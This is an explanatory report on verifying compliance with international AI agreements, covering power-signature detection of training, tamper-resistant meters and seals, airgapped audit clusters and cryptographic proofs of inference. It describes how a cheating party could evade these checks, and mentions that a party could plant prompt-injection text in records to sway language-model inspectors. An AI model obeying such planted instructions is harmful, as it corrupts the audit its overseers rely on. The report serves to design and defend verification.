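Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data. Their software tracks a repeating signal as its frequency drifts, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, because averaging over a full second would smooth away a cycle that repeats every second.

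The Prover can blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each training step. The most effective version hid the training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the software still detected 87% of such runs within a day. In a small test on a real chip, this disguise needed 93% more computing than normal training to reach the same result. This figure might differ for a frontier model.

A battery could hide the rhythm without slowing the training, by charging during each exchange and discharging during each calculation. A site might install one legitimately, to spare the electricity grid from sudden swings in demand. Kimpson and colleagues propose placing a meter between the battery and the accelerators. They also warn that other repetitive work, including some kinds of inference, can resemble training.

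The main training run took 90% of the simulated site's AI power, and the tests covered shares only down to 20%. A secret run on 10,000 of the site's 100,000 accelerators would use about 10%, which is below the tested range. Nobody has yet checked these results against an external meter at a real site with many accelerators. Single-chip experiments are a poor substitute because a lone chip has no other chips to exchange gradients with.

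### Errors in one rack and across the site

The Verifier still has to compare the measured energy with the energy the declared work should have used, because finding a training rhythm does not show how much computing took place. For the 120 kW rack, suppose the meter is accurate to 1% (1.2 kW) and the prediction to 5% (6 kW). If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(1.2² + 6²), or about 6.1 kW, which is roughly the draw of four accelerators. A perfect meter would reduce the combined error only to 6 kW.

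The hidden work could exceed what four accelerators normally do. Part of a chip's power goes to background needs whenever it is running, so extra operations on a running chip use less energy than the average operation. In Kimpson and colleagues' test with 16-bit zeros, the extra operations used about a third less. At that rate, 6 kW would power the work of five or six accelerators.

Independent errors partly cancel when the Verifier adds up the readings from all 1,390 racks, because some readings are too high and others too low. The combined error grows with the square root of the number of racks, so it is about 37 times the error for one rack. Meter errors of 1.2 kW per rack come to only 45 kW across the site, equivalent to the power of 27 accelerators. If the prediction errors were also independent, they would come to about 220 kW, or the power of about 130 accelerators.

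But the Verifier would probably use the same energy model for every rack. If that model's estimates are 5% too high, the errors across all racks add up to 8.3 megawatts, the draw of 5,000 accelerators. Measuring for longer would not reduce the total, since the same error recurs every day. The site-wide balance would then be too uncertain to enforce the illustrative site's limit of 3.2%.

Shared errors can arise unintentionally. Baker and colleagues note that throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day while Meta trained Llama 3, and a hot afternoon affects all the racks at once. A Prover could also create a shared error deliberately, for example by choosing a clock speed at which every chip uses less energy per operation than the Verifier expects.

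The Verifier could correct its model by measuring known jobs on randomly chosen racks. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy use agreed within 2% to 3% when they repeated their measurements on three more A100s. A prediction error of 5% therefore seems plausible for known work on identical chips at a known clock speed, though nobody has demonstrated it across a site. Temperature sensors could help correct for hot afternoons. The Verifier would need either another sensor, such as the proposed antenna, to detect changes in clock speed, or a way to lock the clocks.

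## Protecting the monitoring devices and the site against tampering

Better energy models don't help if the Prover has altered the meters. If every meter at the illustrative site read 3.2% low, the error would hide roughly the energy of a 10^25-operation run every 90 days. The Prover could also bypass the monitoring devices without altering them, by powering some racks from a hidden generator or laying a network cable that passes no tap.

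The Prover has to let a rival's equipment into a building that holds secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that without strong precautions, a tap or sensor could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. A tap that handles model weights might leak some of them, and a device wired into the site's network might interrupt the network during a crisis.

The Prover wants to open and inspect the monitoring devices, but the Verifier wants them to stay shut, because anyone who can open a device can also change it. The parties therefore have to open some units for inspection, seal the others, and control who handles each unit from the factory onwards.

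### From the design to the factory

Baker and colleagues would start with one published design, as simple as possible, that all parties vet and use. A state that hid a function in the shared design would also be installing it in its own data centres. Simplicity matters because people have to read the code. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and despite decades of scrutiny, researchers have found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in recent years. Some open-source hypervisors, the programs that isolate systems running on the same computer, have only tens of thousands of lines.

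An open design reassures both sides, but one side may find a flaw and keep it secret. Baker and colleagues consider keeping some technical details confidential so that a Prover cannot prepare for every check. The confidential part would have to be the analysis of the readings, because a Prover would have no reason to allow hardware on its site that it could not examine.

During manufacture, the Prover's observers watch production and assembly, while the Verifier relies on suppliers it trusts. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail, so many people in the company would normally know about it. This gives observers something to look for, but it is less reassuring if the company's government ordered the change.

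Petrie and Aarne suggest buying the device's processor from three manufacturers and running the same instructions on all three. If one chip gives a different answer, the device uses the answer the other two agree on. This fails if two manufacturers collude, and they note that extra suppliers may also make sabotage through a single altered chip more likely.

### Taking random units apart

Once the devices are built, the Prover can check whether they match the design by dismantling a random sample. If the Verifier has altered 1% of a batch of 10,000 power meters, dismantling 300 gives the Prover a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit, by the same formula that applies to false records. The dismantled meters cannot go into service afterwards, because the Prover might have altered them.

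If the Verifier alters only one meter in the 10,000, the chance of finding it is 3%. One altered meter on one rack may not matter much, but a site may have only a few gateways at its edge, and a gateway with a hidden transmitter could do serious damage. The Prover can protect itself by also choosing at random which units to install. If the factory makes 100 gateways and the Verifier alters one, a Prover that needs a single gateway has a 1% chance of picking the altered one.

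Dismantling a chip means removing its layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer. The examiners first check that the physical layout matches the one the designer disclosed, and then that this layout implements the disclosed circuit. A match doesn't show that the circuit is harmless, so if the other side designed it, the examiners also have to search the design for hidden functions.

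### Why nuclear arms control offers no proof

Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem for decades. An inspector may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead without learning how the warhead is built. The proposed solution, an information barrier, measures the container's radiation, compares the measurement with agreed values and shows only a pass or a fail. The host fears that the device also stores or transmits the measurement, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a pass whatever is in the container. If either side spends time alone with the device, the other has a reason to distrust it.

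Testing cannot rule out a hidden function in a device, because the function might stay dormant until the device receives one particular 64-bit number. Trying all of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possible numbers at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Inspectors can dismantle a unit to learn about it and, statistically, about its batch, but the parties must then use a different unit. Some alterations, such as changed dopants, are very hard to see even in a dismantled chip. So far, both sides have trusted only extremely simple chips.

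In 2026, Ilhan and colleagues surveyed ways of checking a chip's design and fabrication and, according to Cankaya and colleagues, concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could, for example, hide malicious circuits in a component licensed from another company or put a different chip inside a genuine package.

The gateway at the site's edge avoids the problem because it needs no processor that both sides trust. For other devices, the Prover can limit what a hidden function could do. Baker and colleagues propose cutting the devices off from the internet and restricting how much data they send and what the data contain. This would make it harder to use a meter for spying, and harder for the Verifier to reach thousands of devices at once and use them for sabotage. A built-in timer could still trigger sabotage in an isolated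 device, so the safest sensors are those that cannot affect the equipment they measure, such as a coil around a power cable.

### Installation and seals

The Prover also has to worry about the people who install the devices. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times. Escorts at a data centre could make sure that inspectors attached each device only where the parties had agreed and photographed nothing else. The Verifier needs inspectors in the room because the Prover could otherwise connect a working meter to the wrong cable.

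Inspectors need a way to tell whether anyone has touched the device while they were away. Tamper-evident equipment, such as a seal, leaves a trace of interference but does little to prevent it. Tamper-resistant equipment, such as a hardened case, makes interference slow and difficult. Tamper-responding equipment detects the attempt and acts on it, for example by erasing its secret keys.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used one kind of copper and brass seal since the 1960s. Each seal has a number and a unique marking, which the IAEA says inspectors record before attaching it. At a later inspection they replace the seal and take the old one back to headquarters, where specialists check that it is genuine and intact. According to the IAEA's *small device big effect*, inspectors also seal the agency's own surveillance cameras and other equipment.

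A Prover could go on cheating while inspectors wait for headquarters to confirm the result. A newer seal made of aluminium and polycarbonate lets inspectors check it on the spot. It needs no battery and attaches without tools, and the IAEA says that patterns etched into its parts prevent anyone from copying or replacing it undetected. The agency tried prototypes in the field and in extreme conditions, but this is a different test from an attack by a state laboratory that has months to practise on similar seals.

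Manufacturers can also give each device a random physical identifier. MIRI suggests embedding the device's electronics in clear resin mixed with reflective particles. Inspectors photograph the arrangement of particles before installation and compare it later. Anyone who cut into the resin would have to put every particle back in place to avoid detection. This protects the device only after manufacture, since any hidden function already built into the electronics would be sealed in with them.

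Petrie and Aarne report that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt that a Prover could do so across a large fraction of a data centre without being caught. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a Prover wants to hide 3.2% of the site's power, and the Verifier would notice any rack meter that read more than 10% low. The Prover would have to alter about 445 of the 1,390 rack meters. Inspectors checking ten meters at random would have a 98% chance of picking at least one altered meter. If they recognised only half of the altered meters they checked, twenty checks would still give them a 97% chance of catching one. Fairly cheap seals may therefore be enough for rack meters. The few devices at the site's edge need much stronger protection, because altering just one could be enough to deceive the Verifier.

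Repairs complicate sealing because a site with 100,000 accelerators needs them constantly, and inspectors cannot attend every one. Sweden expects a similar difficulty at its planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, where staff will have to seal and unseal transport casks about once a day for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* explains that the IAEA currently lets operators apply seals or remove them, but not both. An operator that did both could open a container between inspections and close it again with a fresh seal. Under the same rule, a data centre's technicians could break the seal on a failed rack, but an inspector would have to attach the new one.

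### Enclosures that respond to tampering

For the most sensitive devices, the parties could use an enclosure with a fine wire mesh in its walls. Drilling or cutting through the mesh changes its electrical properties, and a sensor inside detects the change within milliseconds. The sensor needs a battery so that it keeps working if someone cuts the power. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each enclosure regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors could investigate any that stopped sending it.

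A physically unclonable function needs no battery. It derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure, such as variations in the electrical properties of its mesh. Damaging the mesh destroys the key, so the device can no longer sign its readings. Generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so Petrie and Aarne would combine the two methods.

The best public evidence on such enclosures comes from FIPS 140, a US government certification standard for cryptographic equipment. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, only four devices had the highest rating for this kind of protection. IBM and a company called Private Machines sold them, and nobody had publicly broken one, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say the cost per device is hard to estimate.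 That cost matters because an attack that took a specialist team a month per device would be impractical against hundreds of meters but worthwhile against one gateway.

Petrie and Aarne also describe enclosures that would respond to tampering by permanently disabling the accelerators inside. The Verifier would gain a strong guarantee, but a false alarm could destroy expensive hardware, and the Prover would have to accept a built-in means of sabotage. A monitoring device needs only to erase its own keys in response to tampering, which does the Prover very little harm.

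Enclosing accelerators is harder because they need cooling and repair. A single NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid must pass through the enclosure. Large enclosures are easier to design, but the more chips they contain, the sooner someone has to open them. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of needing repair in a year, an enclosure holding eight would have a 66% chance of staying shut all year, and one holding 72 would have a 2.5% chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the enclosure can stay shut after a few failures.

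### Cameras and surprise checks

Between inspections, cameras can show who approached a device and what they did. Data centres already have cameras, but the Verifier cannot rely on recordings that the Prover controls. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors would more likely install their own cameras and point them at the chips to check that nobody removes, adds or modifies any. Baker and colleagues propose reviewing the recordings on site to protect the Prover's secrets.

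*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the IAEA's purpose-built, tamper-proof cameras are not sold commercially. It proposes using an ordinary Axis security camera instead, because the camera's documentation lists a security chip and digital certificates. But it found no confirmation that the camera records the time and place in its images. Without a trustworthy timestamp, a Prover might be able to present old footage as new.

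Onni Aarne proposed a broader version in the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. Outside parties would have access to tamper-evident cameras and verifiable controls on who enters, as well as the digital proofs that chips can supply. Aarne said in May 2025 that the proposal still needed research, and precise standards that an agreement could refer to.

Unannounced inspections make it harder for a Prover to restore altered equipment before inspectors arrive. The inspectors can compare seals and resin patterns with their records, and open a random sample of enclosures to look for interference. A broken seal might mean cheating or a careless technician. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* examines how the IAEA turns evidence from seals into conclusions about what a state intends, and reconstructs the events that led to Iran's referral to the UN Security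 Council in early 2006. To keep a Prover from describing every broken seal as an accident, a data-centre agreement would need rules for accidental damage, including how quickly the Prover must report it and what happens to the affected racks meanwhile.

Replacing a device raises both concerns again. The Verifier would like to take the old unit away, since laboratory staff have far more time than an inspector to look for tampering. The Prover may refuse if the unit has stored samples of its traffic. A sensible compromise would be to destroy the memory on site in front of both parties and send the rest to the laboratory. The replacement should come from the randomly sampled stock, because a Prover that accepted an unvetted unit would lose the benefit of the earlier checks.

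### Checking the building for other connections

Protecting the taps does little good if data can leave by another route. The IAEA compares nuclear buildings with their declared designs, including during construction, and looks for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues would apply the same check to data centres, to find rooms that could hold undeclared machines. The check is much easier before the walls are closed, so it would give weaker assurance at older sites. Baker and colleagues regard both this check and cameras as supplements, because a determined state could get around them.

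Inspectors also need to know what equipment should be at the site. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a confidential inventory modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA. It would cover chips, servers, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates the idea as hard to achieve soon because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

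Both parties can keep the inventory accurate by watching what enters and leaves the site. Scher and Thiergart propose fencing the site and sending all equipment through a few jointly monitored entrances, as in the continuous monitoring under START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. They rate this as highly feasible within two years, and think the fences and cameras that data centres already have would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them.

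Data might still bypass the taps by radio, by sound, along power lines or cooling pipes, through hidden optical fibres, or in somebody's pocket. MIRI's survey proposes several defences against these routes:

- Metal enclosures around groups of racks weaken radio signals and airborne sound.
- Filters on the power cables remove most signals that do not belong there, and gaps or tanks interrupt the pipes and the water in them.
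- Jammers add noise that the Prover cannot predict. Sensors listen for forbidden signals, either in brief silences or by subtracting the noise, which the Verifier knows.
- Inspectors search for transmitters, undeclared disks and other equipment that has no business in a server.

The aim is to limit leaks to a few kilobits a second, since blocking them entirely would cost far more. Measurements exist for some of the parts. Enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals by about 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, over a wide range of frequencies. Ordinary radios have reduced their own jamming noise by 39 decibels, a factor of about 8,000, by subtracting it. However, an enclosure around AI racks needs large openings for air, power and fibres, so MIRI does not expect it to reach 100 decibels and relies on the other defences to make up the difference.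 The Prover would also want to vet the jammers especially carefully, because they are transmitters that a rival has aimed at its machines.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million a rack, this is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the value of the equipment they protect. For the 1,390 racks at the illustrative site, the parts would cost about $6 million to $26 million. This excludes guards and inspections, and dismantling whole racks could easily become the largest expense. Destroying ten racks would cost $40 million, and if the Prover had hidden something in 1% of the racks, a sample of ten would have less than a 10% chance of including one of them. MIRI therefore suggests dismantling cheaper components that would make good hiding places. Inspectors could X-ray others and compare them with a known good part, as companies already do to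 find counterfeit electronics.

These defences come from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects the parties to an agreement would want to build a prototype and have specialists attack it before relying on the design. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans to test a different design this way, with one team building a monitored server and another trying to defeat it over 18 months. The company sells verification technology, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the opposing team could still expose flaws in the design.

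## Building an airgapped cluster that both sides can trust

Well-protected taps supply hashes that the Verifier can rely on, but the parties still need an airgapped cluster where they can examine the hashed data. The Verifier has to trust the cluster's answer, so it does not want machines that the Prover could have rigged. The Prover does not want its secrets on machines that the Verifier built, because it has to be sure that only the answer leaves the cluster.

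Leaks from the airgapped cluster are more dangerous than leaks elsewhere on the site, because programmable machines in the cluster process the weights and customer data directly on the Verifier's behalf. The parties can tolerate a small leak around the main racks, but Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits from the cluster could matter.

### Who controls the machines and the room

Baker and colleagues say the infrastructure that states still have to build includes small clusters that both sides can physically secure. A simple way to share control is for the Verifier to supply and run the equipment while the Prover controls the room, the communications and the exits. The Verifier then doesn't have to trust the Prover's chips, and a malicious chip can do the Prover little harm if it can't send anything out. But if the Verifier's machines report a violation, the Prover has no result of its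 own to dispute it with.

Cankaya's design uses at least three small clusters, built from different hardware and software by different suppliers. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. The clusters are inside the Prover's data centre, each behind its own air gap. They all receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves until their outputs agree.

Harack and colleagues would instead build a separate data centre that both parties have verified and that runs computations without exposing the data. Cankaya leaves the choice open but prefers to keep the work on the Prover's site, because confidential records then never leave it, even in encrypted form. However, every extra cluster is another place where secrets could leak to the Verifier, and a state with 40 sites would need to guard 120 clusters, compared with three at a shared centre. The shared centre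 would need a secure way to bring in the records, and a successful attack on it could expose data from all 40 sites.

### One audit from challenge to result

When the Verifier challenges a hash, the challenge enters the cluster through a data diode, a link that carries information in only one direction. Without the diode, the Verifier's machines could send secrets out along the same fibre and bypass every check on data leaving the cluster.

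An optical isolator should block light travelling backwards, but Cankaya adds further precautions. Only the sending end has a laser, and only the receiving end has a detector. Splitters on both sides of the isolator let the Prover watch for light travelling backwards.

The Prover then loads the matching traffic, the relevant part of the manifest and the settings it used to run the model. Splitters copy everything to all three clusters, so nobody can give one of them a different version. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hash and replays the job. It also checks that the work complies with the agreement, for example by confirming that the model is on an approved list.

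Some rules require judgement. Checking compliance with a ban on using AI for fraud might need software that can interpret conversations, and Cankaya suggests using language models as inspectors. These inspectors must resist prompt injection, in which a cheating Prover could plant instructions in a record to change the verdict. Better inspectors might catch such text later.

If the three verdicts agree, the result leaves through a re-timer like the one that handles the taps' hashes, and both parties receive a copy. If the clusters find no problem, the result can be just the challenged hash. If they find a violation, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data itself.

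### Using a fast chip without trusting it

Each cluster needs AI accelerators to re-run a large model quickly, but they are so complex that even one party would find them hard to secure. Cankaya therefore separates an "instructor", a small and simple device that its owner trusts, from an "executor", a fast commercial machine that nobody has to trust.

Suppose the Prover's record contains an answer of 120 tokens. The instructor gives the executor the model, the prompt and the settings, but withholds the recorded answer. The executor calculates an answer, and the instructor compares it with the recorded one. An executor altered by a saboteur working for the Prover could return the recorded answer without doing the calculation only if it already had that answer. Otherwise it would have to guess, and even with two plausible choices for each token, there would be about 10^36 possible answers.

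The Prover could get around this protection because it supplies the inputs. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the recorded answer takes up only about 2,100 bits, which the Prover could hide among billions of weights for the altered executor to find. The instructor should therefore accept only weights and prompts that the Prover committed to before the challenge, and allow very little freedom in the settings. A Prover posing as a customer could still write a prompt containing the answer it planned to record, so the Verifier should also buy its executors from suppliers that the Prover is unlikely to control.

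The instructor has to compare bits, read file headers and check that both parties have signed any program before the executor runs it. Cankaya suggests building the instructor from FPGAs, perhaps custom ones. A research system called TrustGuard offers some evidence that such a small device can work. Its guard repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back the output until the results match. TrustGuard's developers tested it in simulation and built an FPGA prototype of the guard from 3,543 lines of hardware code, which is short enough that mathematically proving it correct is realistic. But the guard checks an ordinary processor, and both sides would have to trust the same guard.

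The executors can be the same model of chip that the Prover uses, which makes it easier to reproduce results exactly.

### When the machines share a flaw or disagree

A Prover that wants a false pass has to corrupt all three clusters, since they must agree. A Verifier that wants to hide stolen data in a result has to make the Prover's own cluster produce the same result. Both tasks become much easier if the clusters share a flaw. Suppose each cluster has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. If the flaws are independent, there is a 0.1% chance that all three clusters have one. If any flaw would be in software that all three share, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single cluster.

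There is little evidence on how well using computers with different designs protects against a deliberate attack. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already compare the outputs of redundant computers, but mainly to survive accidental faults. A research design called SAFER PATH spreads a program across untrusted processors and relies on those processors being physically different. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so it did not test whether such differences help. The split between instructor and executor should help, because the parties can focus on making the small instructors different, even if they have to buy similar accelerators.

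If the clusters disagree, the only information released is that they disagree, and the parties investigate. This gives each side a veto, so a Prover that expected to fail an audit could make its own cluster report a pass and turn a clear violation into a technical dispute. A majority vote would remove the veto, but it would also let any two parties that colluded use their clusters to convict an honest Prover or release its secrets. It seems better to require agreement and use the third cluster's result as evidence of which of the other two is wrong.

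The parties could then repeat the audit on spare machines. They would have to agree beforehand on how many repeats to allow and what to disclose at each stage. Cankaya does not design this procedure, but wants it to end with a finding of either error or malice.

### How much each audit may reveal

The Verifier's cluster could also send a message by deliberately causing a disagreement, just as a tap could by producing a wrong hash. The parties have to set a strict limit on such faults, because the cluster can encode information in which checks it spoils. If the Verifier makes 300 checks in a quarter and the parties tolerate up to one fault, there are 301 possible patterns, which can carry about 8 bits. If they tolerate up to three, there are about 4.5 million patterns, which can carry about 22 bits.

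At that rate, the Verifier would never extract a one-terabyte model, which contains 8 × 10^12 bits. But it could extract a 256-bit encryption key in about three years, and the Prover has to load such keys into the cluster if the cluster's internal links are encrypted. Replacing keys regularly would protect only the traffic sent after each replacement. The parties could also release one verdict for the quarter instead of 300, although the Verifier would then learn about a violation later.

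A correct answer can also leak secrets if the Verifier chooses the question. A program could check whether a particular digit of a particular weight is a 7, and all three clusters would return the same correct answer. Both parties therefore have to sign every program and restrict the possible answers. Cankaya cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and may reply only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error", so each reply reveals at most two bits.

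People could physically carry data out of the cluster. Cankaya suggests that a Prover could require inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another. Cameras, sensors or guards would monitor the cluster, including every link in and out. The parties should destroy failed memory modules and drives on site, as they would destroy the memory of a replaced tap.

The cluster doesn't need to keep the records after an audit, because the Prover stores the originals and can load them again. The parties can overwrite the cluster's memory and use memory challenges to confirm the overwriting, as on the Prover's machines. This may not work fully on flash drives, which can have spare capacity that overwriting doesn't reach. Cankaya treats this problem as unsolved. Executors without drives would avoid much of it.

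These precautions are easier in a small installation, and Cankaya thinks three racks might be enough. In one of Cankaya's examples, 200,000 GPUs handle about 1.7 × 10^10 requests a day, or roughly one GPU-second per request. If re-running a request took no longer than the original, one rack of 72 accelerators could check about six million a day. The Verifier needs to check only hundreds or thousands, so the replay could be far slower and three racks would still be enough for inference. Cankaya has yet to work out how to install the machines securely, power them, and feed in data through a device that both sides accept.

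### Trusting the chip maker instead

Confidential computing could replace the three clusters with one commercial server, which would check the records and sign the result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as fast but notes that it requires trust in the hardware vendor and in the protection itself.

Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. The feature could still add a layer of protection inside each cluster. Breaking it there would not by itself let data out of the room.

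### Proving a result without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets the Prover show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data used in it. The Prover first commits to the model's weights, then runs the model and produces a file that the Verifier can use to check that those weights led to the stated answer. The calculation happens on the Prover's own machines, so the Verifier's devices don't have to receive the weights.

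The difficulty has been the amount of computation that proofs require. Cankaya starts from zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day, and 100 GPUs about 10,800. If the Verifier chose the requests at random and every proof succeeded, it could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests were false. The 100 GPUs would be 0.05% of the fleet of 200,000 and would check only one request in 1.6 million.

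By the same calculation, checking the illustrative site would take a modest amount of compute. The Verifier needed 186 checks to catch false records covering 1.6% of the work. At 803 seconds per check, two GPUs could finish these in a day if the site ran a model of this size and its requests were no longer than 2,048 tokens.

Larger models take longer to check, and Cankaya assumes that proving time grows with the square root of model size. A model 100 times larger would then take ten times as long, and 100 GPUs could rule out a false share above 0.28%. This assumption looks optimistic. Xia and colleagues note that the work of proving a matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models, grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. The 13-billion-parameter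 model is 1.9 times as large and took 2.1 times as long, though the two measurements may have used different hardware. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, 100 GPUs would produce only 108 proofs a day for the model 100 times larger and could rule out only a false share above 2.7%.

However, newer systems are much faster than zkLLM:

| System | Model tested | Speed on one GPU | Does it hide the weights? |
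|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 tokens a second (A100) | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 44 tokens a second (RTX PRO 6000) | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | About 110 tokens a second (H100) | Yes |

The models and chips differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve as a research prototype in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could produce about 9,300 such proofs a day, so two H100s could produce more proofs a day than the 100 GPUs in Cankaya's example, though for shorter requests.

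FlashProve still uses about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. That would be too much for every request, but it is practical for a small random sample. For inference, GPU time is therefore no longer the main obstacle to replacing the cluster.

A more serious obstacle is that FlashProve proves the output of a modified model, which uses whole-number arithmetic and always chooses the highest-scoring token. Ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can change the answer. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the modified model's choice at every position. A tap would have hashed the ordinary reply, so an honest Prover could not use such a proof to account for its traffic.

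The Prover could serve the whole-number model to its customers instead. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) measured how much this might reduce quality. The whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. These results suggest the loss might be tolerable, but a treaty would still have to require every monitored service to change how it runs its models.

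Sable covers longer requests than FlashProve and can prove that the service sampled its tokens with an agreed random seed. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. One GPU takes 92.5 seconds to prove a request of 4,096 tokens, so 100 GPUs would produce 20,000 proofs in about five hours.

Hiding the weights is not enough either. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) explains that anyone checking a FlashProve proof needs the prompt and the reply, which a rival state must not see. It also says that the system doesn't hide the model's architecture, handles at most 1,024 tokens, and might leak information about the weights through how long a proof takes to produce.

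For off-chip verification, the Prover would have to prove that a hidden prompt and reply match the tap's hash and that the committed model produces that reply from that prompt. Proving the hash should add little work. Solberg's system can prove one step of the BLAKE3 hash function, which covers 64 bytes, in about three microseconds when it proves many steps at once. At that rate, the 150 frames of 200 bytes behind one of the gateway's hashes would take a few milliseconds.

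Other developers are working on the mismatch with ordinary services. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, aims to produce proofs for replies from unmodified commercial software, but the method needed 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song had not finished showing that the faster form of the proof hides all private data. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* avoids most of the computation by checking a sample of the model's internal values, and the Verifier needs only about 12 milliseconds per proof. However, these proofs contain some of the weights, so a Prover with a secret model could use them only inside a protected cluster.

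Proofs about training are less advanced. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of low-rank adaptation takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters by testing a finished model on inputs that an auditor chooses, instead of proving every training step. Its proving times are sums of separate measurements for each operation, not timings of complete audits. Such a proof can show that the model performs as claimed on those inputs, but the Verifier would still need the training records to find out how the Prover made it.

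## Re-running AI model outputs to see whether they match

To check a declared customer request, the airgapped cluster runs the declared model on the recorded prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer. The two will often differ even when the Prover is honest, because services select words partly at random and chips round their results in ways that depend on what else they are processing. The Verifier has to remove these differences or find a way to distinguish them from cheating.

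### Random choice and rounding

A language model generates one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the service picks a token at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same series from the same starting number, or seed.

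Many services add a random number to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. Suppose "warm" scores 2.00 and "sunny" scores 1.60, and the random numbers are 0.30 and 0.72. The totals are 2.30 and 2.32, so the service writes "sunny". If the Prover records the random number generator's seed, anyone who has it can regenerate the same numbers, so sampling need not prevent an exact replay.

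Rounding is harder to deal with. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives this example:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer loses the 0.1 because it cannot store enough digits to distinguish 10^20 from 10^20 + 0.1. Rounding differences inside a model are usually much smaller, but they matter when two tokens nearly tie. If adding the numbers in another order raised the score of "warm" from 2.00 to 2.03, its total would be 2.33 and the service would write "warm" instead. It would then generate the rest of the answer from a different sentence.

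The order of addition depends on how the software divides the work. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its kernels may split long sums into different blocks when the batch size changes. A different kernel, software version or type of chip may also change how the sums are split. If several chips share a model, each adds up its own part, so the number of chips affects which subtotals they combine.

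Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab argued that outputs differ mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel threads finish, but He and the lab pointed out that most of the kernels involved return identical results when they receive identical input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment from the Thinking Machines Lab article in which the same prompt, sent 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, produced 80 different answers even with random sampling switched off.

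### Making the replay exact

One remedy is to record everything that affects the order of additions. Cankaya and colleagues would require the Prover to log the contents of each batch, the kernel versions, the parallel layout and the seeds. They note that many fast serving programs already reproduce results bit for bit when the hardware, kernels and batch size stay the same.

The log would have to be detailed, because a server can change its batch at every step. To check one answer, the cluster might have to recreate a series of batches. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' requests can also affect which parts of the network process a token, so the Prover might have to supply those requests too.

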